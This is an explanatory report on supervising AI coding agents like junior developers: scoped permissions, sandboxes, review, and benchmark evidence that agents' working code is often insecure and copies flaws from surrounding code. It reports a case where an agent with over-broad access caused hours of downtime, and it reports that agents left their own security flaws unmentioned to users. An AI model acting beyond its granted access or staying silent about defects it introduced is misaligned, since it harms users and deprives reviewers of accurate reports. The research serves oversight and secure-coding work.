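# Supervising AI coding agents as junior collaborators: onboarding, scoped permissions, secure-coding requirements and review

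## Coding agents and the comparison with a junior developer

A coding agent is a large language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and submit changes to software. A surrounding program, called the harness, provides the tools, loads the agent's instructions and enforces limits on what it may do. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Earlier programming assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a developer typed, whereas a coding agent takes a whole task described in ordinary language, works through it in many steps and returns a finished change.

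Many organisations supervise coding agents the way they already supervise new junior developers. They write down how the project works, restrict what the agent can access, and have an experienced developer check the result. Whether this suits an agent depends on how it gets from the request to the finished change.

### One task, from request to merged code

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download their old invoices. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. A developer starts the agent in a copy of that repository and types the request in two or three sentences. Supervision begins with the decision to delegate the task and the wording of the request. If nobody mentions that customers may see only their own invoices, the agent has to infer it.

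The harness usually adds an instruction file to the request. This is a text file of the team's rules, with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent then searches for the code that handles orders, opens those files, and follows their references to others. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that the output of each tool is added to the text the model works from, so every file the agent opens can shape what it writes later. An organisation can decide which files and websites the agent can reach at this stage. Reading carries risks because a file may hold a password, and material from outside may contain a prompt injection, which is text that steers the agent away from its user's instructions.

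Many harnesses can have the agent write a plan before it edits anything. For the invoices, it might propose a new page, a database query and a software library that produces PDF files. A developer who reads the plan can reject the library, or notice that nothing checks who owns an invoice, while one sentence is still enough to correct it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that the developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding early, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

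The agent now edits the code, normally in the developer's own copy, where a bad edit is easy to undo. The team can limit which folders the agent may write to and set secure-coding requirements, which are rules for avoiding particular types of flaw in code. For example, one rule requires parameterised database queries, which pass whatever a customer types to the database as data and never as part of a command. This rule prevents SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software flaw types that researchers use to classify and count the flaws they find.

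To install the PDF library and start the program, the agent has to run commands, which take effect immediately, sometimes outside the repository. The harness may therefore show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve a specific action before the agent takes it. An organisation can choose which actions need approval, or have a separate model, called an automated action reviewer, allow or block them instead of the user. It can also confine the agent to a sandbox, where the operating system or a container limits which files and networks its commands can reach. Wu and colleagues treat code and actions as separate things to check, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code that a reviewer sees.

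The agent then runs the tests, reads the failures and edits the code, repeating this until the tests pass. A team can add its own tests at this stage, along with static analysis, which automatically inspects code for flaws without running it. A test that checks only whether an invoice arrives will pass even if the wrong customer can fetch it, so researchers who measure flaws in agents' code score security separately from whether the code works.

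Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can inspect. Automated checks can then run again, on a server the agent does not control. Reviewers comment, the agent may revise, and someone merges the change into the shared code from which the shop builds its website. The repository's settings can block a merge until a particular person has approved it. On a small task, this review may be the only time anyone other than the requesting developer looks at the work.

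### How much code agents now write

Most professional developers work this way at least some of the time. The broadest figures come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, so it reweighted the answers to keep people familiar with its products from dominating the result. Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower rates. Wu and colleagues cite 31% of developers using agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. The samples differ too much to calculate a precise growth rate, though the rise within Stack Overflow's own surveys is large.

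Using agents daily doesn't necessarily mean handing over most of the work. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, developers estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of their work code in the previous month. They estimated that they had written 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% without any. These figures add up to 112%, which can happen because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The figures also reflect developers' impressions of their own work. Only about 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code, and senior developers were more likely than juniors to say so.

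Individual companies report higher shares, but their wording needs some care. Sun and colleagues write that 75% of Google's new code is agent-generated. The figure comes from Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), an April post in which the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describes the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" and says the share was 50% the previous autumn. "AI-generated" is the broader term, since it can include lines that a developer accepted from an autocomplete tool, and Pichai writes in the same post that Google was only then moving towards truly agentic work. Sun and colleagues also omit the engineers' approval, which is the more interesting detail for supervision. By October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, Pichai was saying that the percentage had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity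 and quality.

Anthropic reports the highest share of code written by AI. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before selling shares to the American public. Citing that filing, Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times the daily volume of 2024. Anthropic did not define a contribution, so the 90% might be a share of lines or of submitted changes, and neither would show how much of the thinking Claude did.

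*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports an earlier disclosure that Claude "led" 26% of the company's model research and development in August. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction. So even at a company that makes coding agents and uses them heavily, close direction was more common in August than delegating most of a task with a high-level prompt.

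### Treating the agent as a new hire

In the TechRadar opinion article *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, a senior director at the software-quality firm Software Improvement Group asks engineering managers to think of an agent as a very fast junior developer who executes well but lacks judgment and context.

Most of the advice that follows concerns access, starting with least privilege, the principle that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. For the invoice task, that might mean access to the order-handling code and a test database of invented customers, but not to real customer data. The agent works in a sandbox so that its mistakes stay there. Access to production, the live system that customers use, comes only after the agent's output has passed tests, scans and human review. A junior developer needs a senior's sign-off to push code to the live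 system, and the author wants an even stricter standard for AI. Oversight should also increase as the agent acts more independently, with logs recording the reason for each action and a way to reverse it.

Teams also give agents written onboarding through the instruction file. A new employee gets a document too, but learns at least as much by asking colleagues. An agent may have only the instruction file and the repository to learn from.

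The TechRadar article's only case involves Kiro, a coding agent that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, were using in December 2025. Reportedly, misconfigured access controls gave the agent broader permissions than intended, and about 13 hours of downtime followed. Amazon called this user error and said Kiro usually needs approval from two people before it acts. Both descriptions can be true. The case supports narrow access reasonably well, and it also shows that an approval rule gives little protection if the underlying permissions are wrong. The rest of the article argues by analogy with a junior developer, and its author works for a business that assesses other companies' code. Least privilege hardly needs the analogy, since security engineers have long applied it to programs that nobody would compare to an employee. The ideas of earned trust and a senior's sign-off depend on the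 analogy much more.

### Where the comparison fits badly

A senior developer can read what one junior writes in a day, but an agent produces much more. Measured by lines of code, an Anthropic engineer who produced 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for more than 4,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the constraint inside the company, as Amdahl's law predicts when speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. There are also many agents to supervise. Huamani puts the number doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August at about 30,000. Requiring a person to read every line before sign-off will hold the agents back to human speed, and reviewers under pressure to avoid that may start approving code they have only skimmed.

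Agents also often start with more access than a junior developer would. A new employee gets a separate account with few permissions, and managers widen them over time. An agent on a developer's computer often runs under that developer's own account, so unless someone restricts it, it can reach the same files, saved passwords and internal services. JetBrains found that senior developers were more likely than juniors to leave most of their code to agents, and seniors tend to have wider permissions, which probably makes the problem worse.

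Juniors also improve with review, and a decent one needs to be told only once why a query was unsafe. The model inside a coding agent does not change as people use it, and each new session starts without the last one's conversation. Some harnesses save notes between sessions, but these help only if the harness loads them and the agent follows them. A review comment does not improve later pull requests unless somebody turns it into a line in the instruction file or an automated test, so a flaw that the team has already fixed can come back. When the vendor releases a new model, the harness may also keep its name and permissions, even though the team granted those permissions because it trusted the old model.

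An agent also cannot answer for its work. A junior developer who deletes a database may have to explain it to a manager or lose the job, and may refuse a reckless instruction for fear of those consequences. An agent faces none of them. Wu and colleagues hold developers responsible for both the code agents write and the actions they take. Some projects have rules for such contributions. The Linux kernel, for example, has a formal policy on code that people write with the help of language models. A junior shares responsibility with the senior who approves the work, but when an agent does the work, the humans are fully responsible, even for actions that none of them saw.

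The word "junior" is perhaps most misleading about skill, because some of these models can carry out very long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, an organisation that tests how well models complete long tasks. METR's estimate for the company's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could then measure. But an agent's ability in one part of the job is a poor guide to its conduct in another. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review code in which they had left a security flaw, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. The agents were asked to look for bugs, which was itself a hint, so this is not the rate at which they would notice a flaw unprompted. In their final messages to the user, three of the five agents never warned about the flaw, and the one that warned most often did so for 11.8% of its flawed code.

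A human who could recognise the mistake that readily would usually not make it, or would at least mention it. Managers rely on this when they use a conversation to judge how closely to check someone's code, but the inference fails with an agent. There is still some room for improvement, because the agent has the relevant knowledge and can use it when asked. Sun and colleagues suggest that harness developers add a review stage after the agent has written the code, in which it may catch defects it has just introduced.

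## Security flaws in code that agents write

Published estimates of the share of working AI-generated code that is insecure range from about a quarter to about nine-tenths. Differences between models explain part of this spread, but much of it comes from how researchers choose tasks and look for flaws.

### How researchers test for security

Functional tests check that a program does what its users want, such as deliver an invoice. People write these tests with ordinary use in mind, so the tests rarely cover what an attacker would try. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives an example from the Vyper compiler. The safe version of one function copies a list's contents before recording the list's new length. If those steps are reversed, the function can write outside the list's memory, but every functional test in the project still passes.

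Static analysis compares code with patterns that experts have linked to flaws. One set of rules works on any number of programs, so checking another program takes little extra work. However, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoBaxBuilder* that static analysers raise false alarms, overlook real flaws and perform unevenly across programming languages. They also struggle to detect when necessary code is missing. A scanner can recognise a dangerous database query, but it may find nothing to match in a function that never checks who owns an invoice.

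An exploit test runs the finished program and attacks it. If the test reaches a record it shouldn't be able to reach, the program has a flaw, and nobody needs to debate whether the code only looks suspicious. But somebody has to write exploits for each application, and a program that passes has withstood only those exploits. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure. As long as the exploits are sound, adding more can lower the share that pass but never raise it.

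That bound can be very loose. *BaxBench* (2025) tests the server-side code that models write for 28 web applications, using exploits that security experts wrote by hand. Von Arx and colleagues had a language model write a new set of exploits for the same applications, then ran both sets against the same solutions. The new set marked more than twice as many working solutions as insecure. False alarms probably explain little of this, since the team inspected all 71 new security tests and found only one that was unsound. They excluded tests for resource exhaustion because, in both sets, these often penalised behaviour that the specification did not rule out. The new set also missed 164 insecure solutions that the experts' exploits caught, mostly because it did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

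Results also depend on the denominator. The secure pass rate is the share of all attempts whose code both works and passes the security tests, so an agent that rarely produces working code will score badly even if all of its working code is secure. The secure share of working solutions is closer to what a team needs to know when deciding whether to merge a change that passes its functional tests.

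### SusVibes

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the SusVibes benchmark to test agents on changes to real software, using security flaws that human developers had introduced and later fixed. They started with about 20,000 public records of security fixes and kept Python projects where the developers had changed the tests along with the code. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it, removed the flawed feature, and produced a request describing what the feature should do without mentioning security. An agent then had to rebuild the feature. The project's existing tests show whether the new version works, and the tests that came with the fix show whether it has the old flaw.

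The 186 tasks come from 100 projects and cover 79 CWE types. On average, a project has 236,000 lines of code and the reference solution changes 175 of them. Zhao and colleagues combined three harnesses with four models, for 12 settings. Each agent could run and revise its code but got one attempt at each task. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of tasks with a working solution and the second is the secure pass rate.

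| Harness | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 18.3 / 6.5 | 21.5 / 5.4 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 19.9 / 8.1 | 36.0 / 9.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 12.9 / 3.8 | 40.3 / 8.6 |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code, but 79.3% of its working solutions failed the security tests. No setting had a secure pass rate above 12.9%. All of these agents had a brief reminder to follow good security practice, so the poor results did not come from saying nothing at all about security. (The section on secure-coding requirements covers the stronger prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried.)

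Agents did worse when a feature spanned several files. With SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, the secure pass rate was 15.4% when the reference solution changed one file and 3.0% when it changed more than two. The 3.0% figure is based on one success in 33 tasks, so it is imprecise, but the other three models also had lower secure pass rates on multi-file tasks.

A comparison by Zhao and colleagues counts against assuming that security automatically improves with general coding skill. It covered only the tasks that all four models had solved functionally. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model overall, produced secure solutions to 30.4% of these tasks, against 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37 tasks in any harness, so the gap amounts to a handful of tasks in each and is weak evidence that Gemini is safer.

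The flaws can be easy to overlook, as in two tasks where the agent's code worked for an ordinary user but was insecure. In one, the agent had to rebuild the part of a web library that keeps users logged in. Its code stored the maximum age of a session and read the session's start time, but never checked whether the session had exceeded that age, so old logins did not expire. In the other, the agent wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework, that returned immediately for some accounts. The secure version does dummy work in those cases, because a difference in response time can reveal which usernames exist.

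SusVibes averages only 3.5 security tests per task, so a solution that passes may still have other flaws. A test can also be too strict and reject a secure solution because it differs from the original developer's. Five software engineers checked the tests for this problem, and Zhao and colleagues revised or dropped the tests that failed this check.

The larger caveat is that the tasks chosen were all features that a developer once wrote insecurely. Zhao and colleagues warn that a user who accepts code once it passes functional tests will leave a vulnerability in the repository about 80% of the time. That figure is fair for features like these, but not for a typical day's work, much of which offers fewer chances to make a security mistake.

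### Results for newer models

Endor Labs, a company that sells software-security tools, runs newer agents on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes two corrections Endor makes to the scores. Endor excludes 21 tasks because their tests demand details, such as the exact wording of an error message, that an agent could hardly guess. It also gives no credit when an agent recovered the published fix instead of working out its own. In one run, this second correction cut the share of solutions counted as secure from 64% to 1.5%.

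In the spring of 2026, agents' ability to write working code was improving much faster than their ability to write secure code. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, produced working solutions for 84.4% of the tasks, but its secure pass rate was 7.8%. The best secure pass rate among 13 combinations of model and tool was 17.3%, from GPT-5.4 in Codex. By September, results had improved. The table combines figures from Haynes with one result from *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026).

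| Harness and model | Working (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Secure share of working solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Cursor, Fable 5.0 | 72.6 | 29 | 40 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 29.7 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 43.9 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 42.9 |

The best secure pass rate more than doubled in about six months, but 57% of Fable 5.1's working solutions still had the flaw. Haynes compares merging code because its tests pass to flipping a coin, which is about right for these tasks. He also calls the rise in the secure share of working solutions, from roughly 30% to roughly 42%, a step change. This is true when comparing each new model with its direct predecessor, but Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%. Fable 5.1 had a higher secure pass rate than Opus 5 because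 it solved more tasks, and its working code was no more likely to be secure.

The harness seems to matter too, because Fable 5.0 scored almost ten points higher in Cursor than in Claude Code. Timeouts and memorised fixes may explain some of that gap, since Compagna (2026) says in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that they lowered the Claude Code result.

Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. Endor repeated one agent's run ten times on 20 tasks and concluded that each score is uncertain by at least two to three points. Scoring decisions can shift results further. The public leaderboard, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, later listed the GPT-5.4 run from March at 21.8%, up from 17.3%. Models may also have seen the original fixes in training, because those fixes are public. Had Endor counted the memorised solutions it confirmed, Opus 5 would have scored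 46.4% and beaten Fable 5.1, so the ranking depends on how well Endor detects memorisation.

Writing new tasks is one way to avoid this problem. Von Arx and colleagues used their automated method to create AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new web applications to be built in 14 programming frameworks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 83% of its solutions working and 36% both working and secure. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with secure pass rates of around 28%. On the original BaxBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code worked about as often (81%), but its secure pass rate was 60%. The new applications are larger on average, but size can't fully explain the drop, because the model reached only 36% even on the simplest group, where each application offers a single function. More thorough exploits probably account for much of it. These results are mostly for 2025 models working without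 a harness. In a side experiment on the older BaxBench applications, adding a harness improved results slightly but left most of the gap.

Newer runs of BaxBench look more encouraging. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three October runs of 28 applications each, all without security instructions. When the model wrote the code directly, 17 of 26 working solutions were secure. In the two runs where an agent wrote it, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 were secure. The samples are small, and the runs used the original exploits, which von Arx and colleagues showed to be lenient.

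The same model can score very differently on the two benchmarks. Compagna gives Claude Opus 4.5 a secure pass rate of 56.1% on BaxBench and 10.1% on SusVibes. He argues that writing a new application is easier than fitting a change safely into a large existing one. This is plausible, but how the tasks were selected may matter just as much. A BaxBench application offers several opportunities to make common mistakes, whereas each SusVibes task involves one that a developer has already made.

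### Flaws with a standard fix

Average scores also don't show the large differences between types of flaw. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, has tested more than 150 language models on 80 small tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do, and Veracode's own static analyser checks the result for one of four flaws. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), which added models from Anthropic (Claude 4.5 and 4.6), Google (Gemini 3) and OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and 5.2), reports that 55% of the results were secure.

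None of the four flaws had a rate close to the 55% average. Models avoided SQL injection in 82% of tasks and outdated encryption methods in 86%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which text from one user can run as code in another user's browser, in only 15%, and log injection, in which a user's text can falsify a program's records, in 13%. Weighted equally, these four rates average 49%, so the breakdown and the 55% figure may cover different sets of models. Either way, the average depends heavily on which flaws were tested.

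SQL injection and outdated encryption have standard fixes that a programmer can apply where the flaw occurs. A parameterised query is safe whatever the rest of the program does, and examples are common in the public code that models learn from. Cross-site scripting also has well-known fixes, but to apply them the programmer must know where a piece of text came from and where it will end up. Veracode attributes the poor results to this need to trace data through a program. The test may exaggerate the difficulty, because a model that is given only one function cannot check whether other code makes the text safe, whereas an agent with access to the whole repository could.

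Veracode found almost no progress over two years, unlike Endor, but the two companies measure different things. Veracode's later report, described in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026), gives an average of 56%, with GPT-5.5 the best at 68%. Veracode gives a model one function to complete and checks it with a scanner, while Endor lets an agent explore a project, run the code and revise it. Progress on Endor's tasks could therefore come partly from better use of tools. Veracode also describes its results as a gap between working code and secure code, but it measured whether the code had valid syntax, which is a much weaker requirement than working.

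An agent may know a standard fix but not notice where to apply it. In Endor's spring results, the 13 combinations averaged a secure pass rate of 5.9% on 70 tasks involving injection flaws, which include SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Agents did better on tasks involving regular expressions, which are search patterns that can run very slowly on certain inputs. The best combination handled half of those tasks securely. An agent can usually fix this kind of flaw by replacing the pattern, without understanding the rest of the program.

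### Flaws that depend on context

For many flaws, no line of code is wrong on its own. This invented Python function is a possible version of the invoice download:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def download_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = get_invoice(invoice_id)
    return send_file(invoice.pdf_path)
```

The function requires a login and returns the right file. But it never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it. Two more lines before the last one would fix it:

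```python
    if invoice.customer_id != current_user.id:
        abort(404)
```

The correct check depends on the shop's rules. For example, an accountant might be allowed to see every invoice, or a company's employees might share invoices. A scanner with general rules doesn't have this information, and neither does an agent unless the request or the repository provides it.

DryRun Security, which sells an automated code reviewer, looked for security flaws in applications that agents built from scratch. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that the company tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent built a family allergy tracker and a browser racing game from prompts that contained no security guidance. Of the 30 pull requests, 26 contained at least one flaw.

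All three agents wrote flawed access control in both applications, most often by requiring no login for a sensitive operation. The racing game also had errors in its business logic, the rules specific to an application. Its server accepted scores and balances from the player's device without checking them, so players could award themselves points even if the code was otherwise correct.

The agents wrote some protections but did not apply them where they were needed. Every codebase contained a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests someone can make in a given time, for example to slow down password guessing, but no agent had connected it to the application. The agents had also written a working login check for the game's ordinary requests but did not apply it to the separate channel for live play. A reviewer who searches these projects for a rate limiter or a login check will find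 one, so it is more useful to verify that the program uses it where it is needed.

Unsafe defaults are settings that leave a program exposed unless somebody changes them. In the game, all three agents included a fallback secret in the code that signs login tokens. If the operator forgets to set a private one, the application still runs, but with a secret that anyone who can read the code knows. The fallback is also a leaked secret, and deleting the line later does not fix this because a repository keeps old versions of its files. Programs can also leak secrets through their logs. None of Endor's 13 spring combinations securely solved a task that involved sensitive information in logs.

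DryRun reports 143 issues across 38 scans, but the last scans of the six finished applications found a total of 53. The larger number must include flaws that the agents later fixed or that more than one scan counted. The allergy tracker also had nine issues before the agents began, and Codex's finished version had eight. All of these counts come from DryRun's own product. The company says in the same report that simpler scanners miss this class of flaw, which is probably correct but is also its sales argument.

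An agent can get context right if it reads enough of the project. One of Endor's tasks was to make Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, display its error log. The original version used a route that skipped the login check, and every combination before Fable 5.1 failed the task. Fable 5.1 first read the files that handle logins, found that this type of route skipped the check, and chose one that did not. Reading the project does not guarantee safe code, because an agent can also copy flaws from existing code, as the next section explains.

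Agents can also make mistakes with dependencies, the outside libraries that a program uses. An agent may choose an outdated version with known flaws, or name a library that doesn't exist, which becomes dangerous if somebody later publishes harmful code under that name. SusVibes deliberately excludes flaws in outside libraries, and Veracode's four flaw types don't include them either, so a good score on these tests isn't evidence that an agent chooses libraries safely.

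### Flaws found in published software

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers select, so they cannot show how many flaws reach real users. To try to count them, Georgia Tech's SSLab runs *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which are catalogue entries for individual software flaws) and similar security advisories. From May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, it linked 78 CVEs to AI coding tools, 43 of them rated critical or high.

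The lab's software starts with the fix for a known flaw and traces the repaired lines back to the commit (a saved set of changes) that introduced them. It then checks that commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. If it finds one, it uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw.

This process misses most flaws. Vibe Security Radar scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% had a fix it could start from. According to its methods page, it cannot cover closed-source software or tools that leave no signature. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that Claude Code users can replace the signature with any text, Cursor users can switch it off, and Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its Visual Studio Code editor in three consecutive releases. Such a change in default could raise or lower the Radar's count even if the code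 that agents write stayed the same.

The method can miss many AI-written flaws when the traces of AI use are gone. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, has more than 300 security advisories and seems to have been written largely by AI tools, but most of the traces have disappeared. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the Radar, told *The Register* that his team could confirm only about 20 cases there. In *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he calls the overall count of 78 a lower bound and warns against treating it as a ratio. It is about 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories, but that is not the share of flaws that AI caused, because the remaining advisories include an unknown number of AI-written flaws.

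The count can also be too high. The tracing sometimes picks the wrong commit, and the language model may misjudge a borderline case. A signature shows that a tool contributed to a commit, but a developer may have written the faulty line.

The same problem affects comparisons between tools. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the detected cases, and Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures. A tool that leaves no trace of its involvement would look safer on this measure.

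The lab found about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. More people were using agents by then, and each was probably producing more code, so the total would have grown even if the code had become somewhat safer. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how much code AI wrote each month.

Scans of published code come closer to measuring how often flaws occur. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files in public repositories whose authors had credited AI tools, and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) quotes their finding that 12.1% of the files contained at least one detectable flaw. This is far below the failure rates on SusVibes, as expected given that many of the files do nothing sensitive. Static analysis would also miss most of the context-dependent flaws described above.

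### Comparison with human developers

None of this establishes that agents write less secure code than people do. SusVibes doesn't allow a fair comparison, because Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original developer's version worked but failed the security tests. The human secure pass rate is therefore zero by design, and an agent that scores 11.8% does better on these tasks than the developers who first wrote the features. This doesn't show that agents are safer either, because the benchmark leaves out all the features that developers got right the first time.

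The other tests have no human group. BaxBench, AutoBaxBench and Veracode compare models with one another. DryRun found flaws in 26 of 30 pull requests but did not have human programmers build the same two applications, though two or three small teams would have given that figure some context. The Radar can't provide a comparison either, because its remaining advisories mix human-written flaws with AI-written ones that it failed to identify as such.

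*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes static analysis of code immediately before and after AI-written commits in more than 6,000 real repositories. The comparison shows which issues each commit added or fixed, but not what a person would have written instead.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, provides the closest thing to a human baseline. It found that AI-written commits were followed by human bug fixes less often than chance would predict, the opposite of what one would expect if agents were generally adding many bugs. But the result covers bugs of every kind, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years because the program seems to work. The census also suggests that developers give agents a disproportionate share of bug-fixing and maintenance, which may be less likely to cause new problems than building features.

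A fair comparison of agents and human developers would give both the same tasks, without warning either about security, and run the same exploits against their programs. None of the studies described here did that. For now, the evidence that agents' working code is often insecure is much stronger than the evidence that a human developer would have done better.

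## How flaws in existing code spread into new code

Before writing a new function, an agent usually looks for similar code in the repository and uses it as an example. Teams generally want this because it keeps new code consistent with the rest of the project. But the example may contain an unnoticed security flaw, and an agent that follows it closely will copy the flaw into the new function.

Simpler AI tools had this problem years before agents did. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finish a function that removes an email address from a database. None of Copilot's 18 valid suggestions allowed SQL injection when the researchers placed a separate, safe database function above it, but 17 of 18 did when they made that function unsafe.

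Even code that no longer runs can have this effect. Developers often disable old code by turning it into comments. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that flawed commented-out code led Copilot and Cursor to produce more defects, and that telling the tools to ignore it cut the defects by at most 21.84%. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that predict a developer's next edit from recent activity. In one test, the researchers typed a password into the code and immediately undid the change, and in all 100 trials the model suggested putting the password back.

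These tools assemble the model's context automatically. An agent chooses which files to open, can run the code it writes, and often has considerable security knowledge, so one might expect it to detect and avoid a flawed example.

### The same task in different surroundings

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this expectation in two experiments, published in November 2026. In both, they gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

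The first experiment had 96 web-backend tasks, which were 24 applications from AutoBaxBench, each in four programming frameworks. The agent had to write each new application in a folder, and the researchers varied what was beside it: no other applications, up to five finished secure ones, or up to five finished insecure ones. The agent did not need these neighbours for its task, and the prompt did not mention them. Every neighbour shared at least one possible flaw type with the new application. The researchers made the secure version of each neighbour by patching its flaws, then checked that both versions worked.

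The second experiment used real C and C++ projects and memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory outside the area it should use. The tasks came from *CyberGym* (2025), a collection of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 projects. For 804 of them, the fix changed a single function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the repository. Sun and colleagues reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20, from c-blosc2, FFmpeg, Ghostscript, libxml2 and OpenSC. They removed the code around each flaw and asked the agent to write the missing part from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention the flaw.

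Each of these 20 tasks came with two versions of the repository. In one version, the similar code contained the kind of safety check the new code needed, and in the other it did not. One version was the original, and the researchers made the other by editing the similar code by hand. They confirmed that their edits neither fixed the flaw in the target function nor opened another route to it. There was no neutral version, because an agent cannot complete such a task without the surrounding project.

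Both experiments tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, which is from the Chinese company Z.ai. The C/C++ experiment also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. Each agent attempted every backend task three times in each situation, for a total of 288 runs. Each attempted every C/C++ task five times with each version of the repository, for a total of 100 runs.

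### Measuring the gap

The main measure is again the secure pass rate. For a context *C*, meaning one version of the surrounding code, it is

S(C) = (1/N) × Σ wᵢsᵢ

where N is the number of runs, wᵢ is 1 if the code from run *i* works and 0 if it does not, and sᵢ is 1 if the code passes every security test for the task and 0 if it fails any. The context gap is the difference between secure and insecure surroundings:

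G = S(secure context) − S(insecure context)

A backend application "works" if it passes its functional tests, and it must also withstand exploits for every flaw type that applies to it. The C/C++ tasks have looser criteria. The code "works" if the project builds, and it passes the security test if one input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggers it.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap. In the C/C++ tasks, it succeeded in 91 of 100 runs when the surrounding code was secure and in 42 of 100 when it was insecure, so G = 0.49. Some failures may be failed builds or timeouts, but there is no obvious reason why either would be so much more common with insecure surrounding code.

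A task from OpenSC, which is software for using smart cards, shows how this happens. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to complete a function that builds a file path by adding two bytes to an existing one. Another file in the project does the same for a different type of card. In the secure version of the repository, that file first checks that the path has room for two more bytes. The agent found the file, said it would apply the block "verbatim", and copied it with the check included. In the insecure version the check was missing, so when the agent again copied the logic, its code crashed on the test input.

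### How large the effect is

The table gives the results for agents that received no extra instructions, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Average | Individual agents |
|---|---|---|
| Backend: insecure neighbours against none | −3.4 | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Backend: secure neighbours against none | +4.4 | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Backend: secure against insecure neighbours | 7.8 | up to 12.5 |
| C/C++: secure against insecure surroundings | 35.4 | 25.0 to 49.0 |

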